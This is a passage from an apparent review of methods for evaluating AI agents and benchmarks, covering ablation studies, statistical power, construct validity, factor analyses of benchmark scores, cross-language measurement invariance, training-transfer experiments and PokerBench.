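Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a scaffold for Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards and fights a long series of battles. Human players win 16% of their attempts at the lowest difficulty. (Much stronger AI now exists for this game, as *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an expert-level player.) The scaffold writes a new prompt for every decision from separate layers of information, so researchers can remove one layer without changing the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games with each of five versions:

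| Version | Wins |
|---|---|
| No learned material and a basic prompt | 3 of 10 |
| Full prompt | 4 of 10 |
| Full prompt and strategy guides written by people | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt and strategy guides filled in from templates | 6 of 10 |
| Full prompt, human-written guides and summaries of past games | 6 of 10 |

The main result is an increase from three wins to six with the strategy guides, which the scaffold retrieves when a relevant situation arises. Cheng and colleagues call this suggestive but not statistically significant. If the guides made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time, given nine wins in the 20 games. The version with three wins also has a different prompt, so only the increase from four wins to six isolates the effect of the guides, and it is weaker evidence still.

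With ten games per version, a significance test at the usual 5% level can detect only very large differences. If one version wins three games, the other has to win at least nine for the difference to be significant. If the guides raised the win rate from 30% to 60%, an experiment of this size would have only about a 12% chance of a significant result. Researchers would need roughly 40 to 50 games per version to raise that chance to 80%, and nearly 400 to have the same chance of detecting an increase from 40% to 50%.

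Comparing several versions makes chance differences more likely. If all five versions had a true win rate of 50%, the gap between the best and worst would average more than three games, and the actual gap was three. The equal results in the last three rows also do not show that summaries of past games are useless, because a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in ten games.

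Cheng and colleagues also gave two other models the guides and summaries, which came from Gemini's games. Neither model won any of its five games with or without this material. With the material, a score based on progress through the game rose from 14.6 to 26.9 for Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 41.3 to 33.8 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Material from one model's games may harm another model, but with five games each, both changes could be due to chance.

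### When agents adapt to the loss

An ablation usually measures the damage just after a component is removed. In the example at the beginning, the agent did 12 points worse when its messages were first blocked, but only 2 points worse after it had learned to play without them. The first figure is more relevant to a developer worried about a sudden failure, and the second to one deciding whether to build the component.

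An agent may adapt to losing a component without retraining if another component can do the same job. Suppose an agent can recover a forgotten fact from its notes or by searching its history. It wins 60% of its games with either method or both, and 20% with neither. Removing either method alone doesn't change the win rate, but removing both lowers it by 40 percentage points. An analyst who tested one removal at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need to remember anything. Shapley values avoid this mistake by assigning 20 percentage points to each method.

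Anwar and Georgalos found a similar pattern with people. Cooperation was 85% when players could chat before every round, 84% when they could chat only before the first and 49% when they couldn't chat at all. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that removing the later conversations made almost no difference because the AI nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little need for later conversations to restore cooperation.

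The effect of removing a component can also depend on whether the agent knows it is gone. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), the silent version of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma removes the prompts for messages and tells agents that they cannot communicate, so they can choose strategies that don't depend on promises. If the software instead discarded an agent's messages without telling it, the agent might rely on an agreement that its partner had never seen. This would probably do more damage, but part of the damage would come from the agent's false belief rather than the lack of communication.

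Other players adapt as well. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Gemini agents cooperated 99.5% of the time with public messages, 55.5% with no messages and only 31.5% when all messages were private. The paper attributes this to side deals and promises that nobody could enforce. Removing only the public channel would therefore reduce cooperation more than removing all communication.

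## Testing whether a component measures a real skill

When researchers block an agent's messages, they know what they removed. If they instead name a factor "communication", they still have to show that it measures communication, and most methods for checking this come from psychology.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to state how an attribute should relate to other attributes and to things they can observe, and then test those relations. They called these relations a nomological network, from a Greek root meaning "lawful" (Trochim, *The Nomological Network*).

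For a communication factor, the network might predict that agents with high scores change people's minds more often and win more often in games where players can talk, but lose that advantage in the same games without messages. It might also predict that the scores don't depend on the size of the map. If high scorers keep their whole advantage when nobody can talk, the factor probably measures something else. But a failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the score, the theory or the experiment is at fault.

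Few researchers go this far. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because hardly anyone tests such a network. Benchmark makers do no better. In the 445 benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, the 53.4% with some evidence of validity include articles that only argue that their tasks resemble real work. Just 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of the same kind, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. (The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.)

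### Two skills measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a more practical check. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, explains that the network was useful in theory but came without a method. In Campbell and Fiske's design, researchers measure at least two skills with at least two methods each and compare the correlations. For example, they could test tactics and communication with multiple-choice quizzes and again with full games. These invented correlations show two ways it could turn out:

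| Pair of scores | What the pair shares | If skill matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics quiz, tactics game | Skill | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Communication quiz, communication game | Skill | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Tactics quiz, communication quiz | Format | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tactics game, communication game | Format | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Tactics quiz, communication game | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |
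| Communication quiz, tactics game | Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A claimed skill needs convergent evidence (different measures of it agree) and discriminant evidence (measures of different skills agree less). The "skill" column has both. In the "format" column, a high score on the tactics quiz mostly indicates that an agent is good at quizzes.

Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that the full matrix also contains the reliability of each score. Reliability matters because random error weakens every correlation. If two tests of the same skill each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores can't be expected to correlate above 0.5, even if both tests measure exactly that skill. Modern versions of the method estimate skills and formats as latent variables, but according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these versions have convergence problems and don't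 clearly distinguish skills from formats.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 53 language models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main comparisons. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks for the same capability did.

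Results on individual questions showed the same pattern. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one shared ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved predictions by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore differed at least as much from each other as from a knowledge benchmark.

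This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because a dominant general factor raises all these correlations and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for it. The clearest separation they found was between refusing harmful requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals, where treating them as separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062. Even that result could reflect a single trait, how readily a model refuses, because models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

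Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with the refusal tests that a language model judged. However, some combinations of concept and format had no benchmark, so the two effects are partly confounded.

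The method can also identify individual benchmarks that may not measure what they are meant to. BBQ is a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer who reports only this score could mistake better reasoning for less bias.

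Desai and colleagues left out multi-turn tasks, so their results don't show whether agent skills such as planning and tool use are easier to separate.

### Whether the skill causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They reject correlations as the foundation for validity.

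If the training that makes agents better communicators also makes their messages longer, message length might correlate at 0.9 with communication skill and rank agents quite well. But if better communication doesn't itself lengthen the messages, message length isn't a valid measure of it, and making an agent wordier wouldn't improve its communication. A factor named after its highest-loading benchmarks has the same weakness until somebody shows what differs between the agents and how that difference changes their scores.

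*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three authors, accepts that a latent variable can cause scores, but argues that in a model of differences between people, this relation doesn't apply to the individual person. To draw conclusions about individual people or agents, researchers have to model what happens within each one.

### Do economic benchmarks measure a separate skill?

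*One Capability or Many?* applied two validity tests to the same data to check whether four economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability, and got opposite results. The four cover professional work (GDPval), tasks in a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench v2.1), conversations that require tools (τ²-Bench) and banking procedures (τ³-Banking). Another eight benchmarks cover areas such as science, coding, long documents and following instructions.

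The data came from a leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and included 421 model configurations. (One model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the main tests used those. The study fixed four hypotheses in advance, one of them in two parts:

| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of the variance that benchmarks share | 74.5%: supported |
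| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5%: supported |
| Adjusting for release date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | Fell 14.9 points, to 59.6%: narrowly missed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps such a factor | It kept only one factor in total: not supported |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval above zero, and most of the four benchmarks improve | Gain of 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055): supported, but only with linear methods |

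The project's file timestamps place the plan 59 minutes before the data, but they are weaker evidence of that order than a public registration would have been. The near miss in the third row means little, because the interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one configuration per model, the fall was 24.1 points.

When the analysis extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalizes made-up answers. Its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for the factor.

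The predictive test held out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or the models' levels on three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance, and the factors explained 81%. This difference is the gain of 0.037, since each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1.

Those figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. A second linear method gave a gain of 0.036, but with two methods that combine many decision trees, using factors instead of the average increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The plan hadn't specified a method. Ridge is a reasonable choice, because the tree-based methods were less accurate even with the plain average, and 96 configurations give them little to learn from. Still, the interval from 0.019 to 0.055 is for ridge alone and doesn't include the uncertainty about which method to use.

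The gain isn't specific to economic skills either. With ridge regression, the factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by 0.048 on average. The study also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, so the other three remained among the predictors. Hiding all four together would have been a harder test.

The comparison may also favor the factors, because a single factor with well-chosen weights might have beaten the plain average. The study's first factor explained only 11% of the variance on its own, but that is so much less than the plain average explained that the factor's scores were probably poorly estimated.

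### How the two tests can disagree

A small skill can improve predictions without being large enough to count as a factor. Suppose all twelve benchmarks load 0.9 on general ability, and the four economic ones also load 0.3 on a narrow economic skill. This skill explains 9% of the variance in each of the four.

The second eigenvalue would then be 0.37 (the actual value was 0.91). With 96 configurations, parallel analysis keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1.57, so it would miss the economic skill. A good predictor could still use the skill when predicting one economic benchmark by giving extra weight to the other three. This would reduce the error from 0.163 with a plain average of all eleven to 0.126, a gain of 0.037, the same as in the study.

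Both results could therefore come from a real but narrow skill, a shared scoring format, or a few companies' decision to train for office work. The tests can also disagree in the other direction, because three near-copies of one benchmark will produce a strong factor even if it predicts nothing except those three copies.

### The same test in different groups

Scores from different groups of agents are comparable only if the test relates to the skill in the same way in each group, which is called measurement invariance. For example, if a negotiation test requires offers in a data format that only one developer trained its agents to use, other developers' agents will score lower even if they negotiate equally well.

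Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested language models on the same questions in different languages. They gave 102 models 250 mathematics problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models 400 questions from the MMLU exam in each of seven. They then estimated how much harder or easier each translated question was than its English version, after allowing for some languages being harder overall.

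Dhar and colleagues found that, on average, 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the exam questions had shifted significantly. The typical shift in mathematics was 1.14 logits, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 76% or 24%. Swahili had the highest share of shifted exam questions, at 69%. These percentages leave out the most stable quarter of the questions, which they used as a fixed reference. If none of those shifted, about 36% of all the mathematics problems and 24% of all the exam questions did.

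Discrimination, or how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, was even less stable across languages. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical order), the similarity between languages was 0.54 when mathematics problems were ranked by difficulty, but only about 0.18 when they were ranked by discrimination. An evaluator who selects the most informative questions in English therefore can't assume that they will be the most informative in Swahili. The models tested all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the strongest models.

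The same check applies to comparisons between model families, between scaffolds, and between AI agents and people. If a scaffold makes half the questions in a planning test easier for reasons unrelated to planning, agents in that scaffold will appear to plan better.

### Training one skill and watching the others

A more direct test is to train agents in one skill at a time and apply Sternberg's criterion, that separate skills can each change without the other. Training in tactics should raise only the tactics score, and training in communication only the communication score. Researchers should say in advance which scores ought to stay the same, because they can usually find an explanation afterwards for whichever scores changed.

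Unlike comparisons between agents, this test also changes an individual agent. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) responds to the philosopher Weinberger's claim that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within each subject. A developer needs a skill that can change within one agent, whether or not Weinberger is right about causes in general.

The training experiment in *lmgame-Bench* provides part of such a test. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simplified version of either Sokoban or Tetris, then tested it on other tasks:

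| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, small board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, larger board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one type of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two types of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks), in text | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
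| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD (database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Training on either game improved performance in the other, as well as in block stacking and online shopping, but not in mathematics or database queries. This is consistent with a planning or spatial skill separate from mathematics and coding.

The details make it less certain that this skill is planning. Sokoban training more than tripled the score on two-dimensional Blocksworld but didn't help with the text version, which also requires planning. The model may have become better at reading grids. WebShop has no grid, but it takes place over many turns, like the training games. The model started at only 7.0 there, so it may have learned mainly how to act one turn at a time in the required style.

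The experiment also did not test the reverse, whether training on mathematics leaves game scores unchanged. GSM8K left little room for improvement, since the model already got nearly 90% right.

These results differ from the correlations in the same paper. When the researchers predicted the models' Sokoban rankings from five groups of benchmarks, mathematics and coding received the largest weights, yet training on Sokoban improved neither. Stronger models may be better at all three without the three sharing a skill. Alternatively, mathematical ability may help with Sokoban even though practice at Sokoban doesn't help with mathematics. To show that, the researchers would have had to improve a model's mathematics and then test it at Sokoban, which they did not do.

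### A poker test that predicts who wins

Developers often defend a benchmark by showing that its scores predict win rates. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *PokerBench*, wrote 11,000 poker situations and scored models on how often they chose the optimal action and bet size. Optimal here means that no opponent can exploit the strategy. They then took one model, Llama-3-8B, at three stages of training on similar situations, and had the versions play 50,000 hands against each other:

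| Match | Scores | Winner's gain per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Late against middle | 78.3% and 66.0% | 24.8 big blinds |
| Middle against early | 66.0% and 58.6% | 35.0 big blinds |
| Late against early | 78.3% and 58.6% | 50.9 big blinds |

The version with the higher PokerBench score won every time. But the three versions differ only in how long they trained, and training may have improved their bluffing, bet sizes and judgement of hands all at once. A test of any one of these skills might have predicted the same winners, so the matches don't show which skill PokerBench measures.

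The late version then lost to GPT-4 by 22.2 big blinds per 100 hands, even though GPT-4 had scored only 53.6% on the benchmark. Zhuang and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures play against an optimal opponent, whereas the opponent in a match is imperfect. GPT-4 sometimes made an early bet that is rare in optimal play, so Llama had seen little of it in training. GPT-4 made this bet in 15 hands and won all of them.

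This reversal could still be luck, because the match lasted only 1,000 hands. If the results varied as much from hand to hand as Pluribus's did before correction for luck, the standard error would be about 28 big blinds per 100 hands, which is larger than GPT-4's margin.

Whether a test is valid also depends on which result it is supposed to predict. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but still won chips at a high rate, because it beat a few of them by large margins. A test that predicts how many chips a model wins might therefore not predict how many opponents it beats.

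In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju used seven models' answers to try to split the PokerBench score into skills. An analysis that didn't specify the factors in advance favored a single factor. Sattiraju then assigned each situation to one of four abilities, according to whether the right action was to fold, check, call or bet. The four-ability model predicted hidden answers much better than the one-ability model, and adding categories such as bluffing improved the predictions further.

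The one-ability model was a weak baseline, since it predicted hidden answers worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have (an average log-likelihood of −0.88 per answer, compared with −0.69). The four-ability model reached −0.60, so the labels do contain real information, though not necessarily about skill. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest estimated ability of any model at calling and the lowest at the other three actions, which Sattiraju attributes to indiscriminate calling. In PokerBench, each of the four actions is correct about equally often, so a model that always called would be right about 25% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B was right 27% of the time.

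A better measure of calling would be how often a model calls when it should, minus how often it calls when it shouldn't. A model that always calls would then score zero.

### When prediction is enough

A component, like a general factor, can be useful for prediction regardless of what produced it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) treat this use of a test separately, as criterion-oriented validation. A company that wants to estimate scores on an expensive benchmark from a few cheap ones has no reason to remove the effect of model size, as Kearns did, if size helps the prediction. A Game Arena profile could also help someone choose a model for a new board game, even though the profile can barely separate planning from tactics.

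This defense works as long as the new agents and tasks resemble those behind the prediction. It is weaker when a test moves to another language or a new kind of training breaks the old correlations, and it fails when developers use the component as a target. Qwen2.5-7B's "ability" to call predicts well how it will answer the next question where calling is right, but a developer could raise any model's score on that component by teaching it to call every time.
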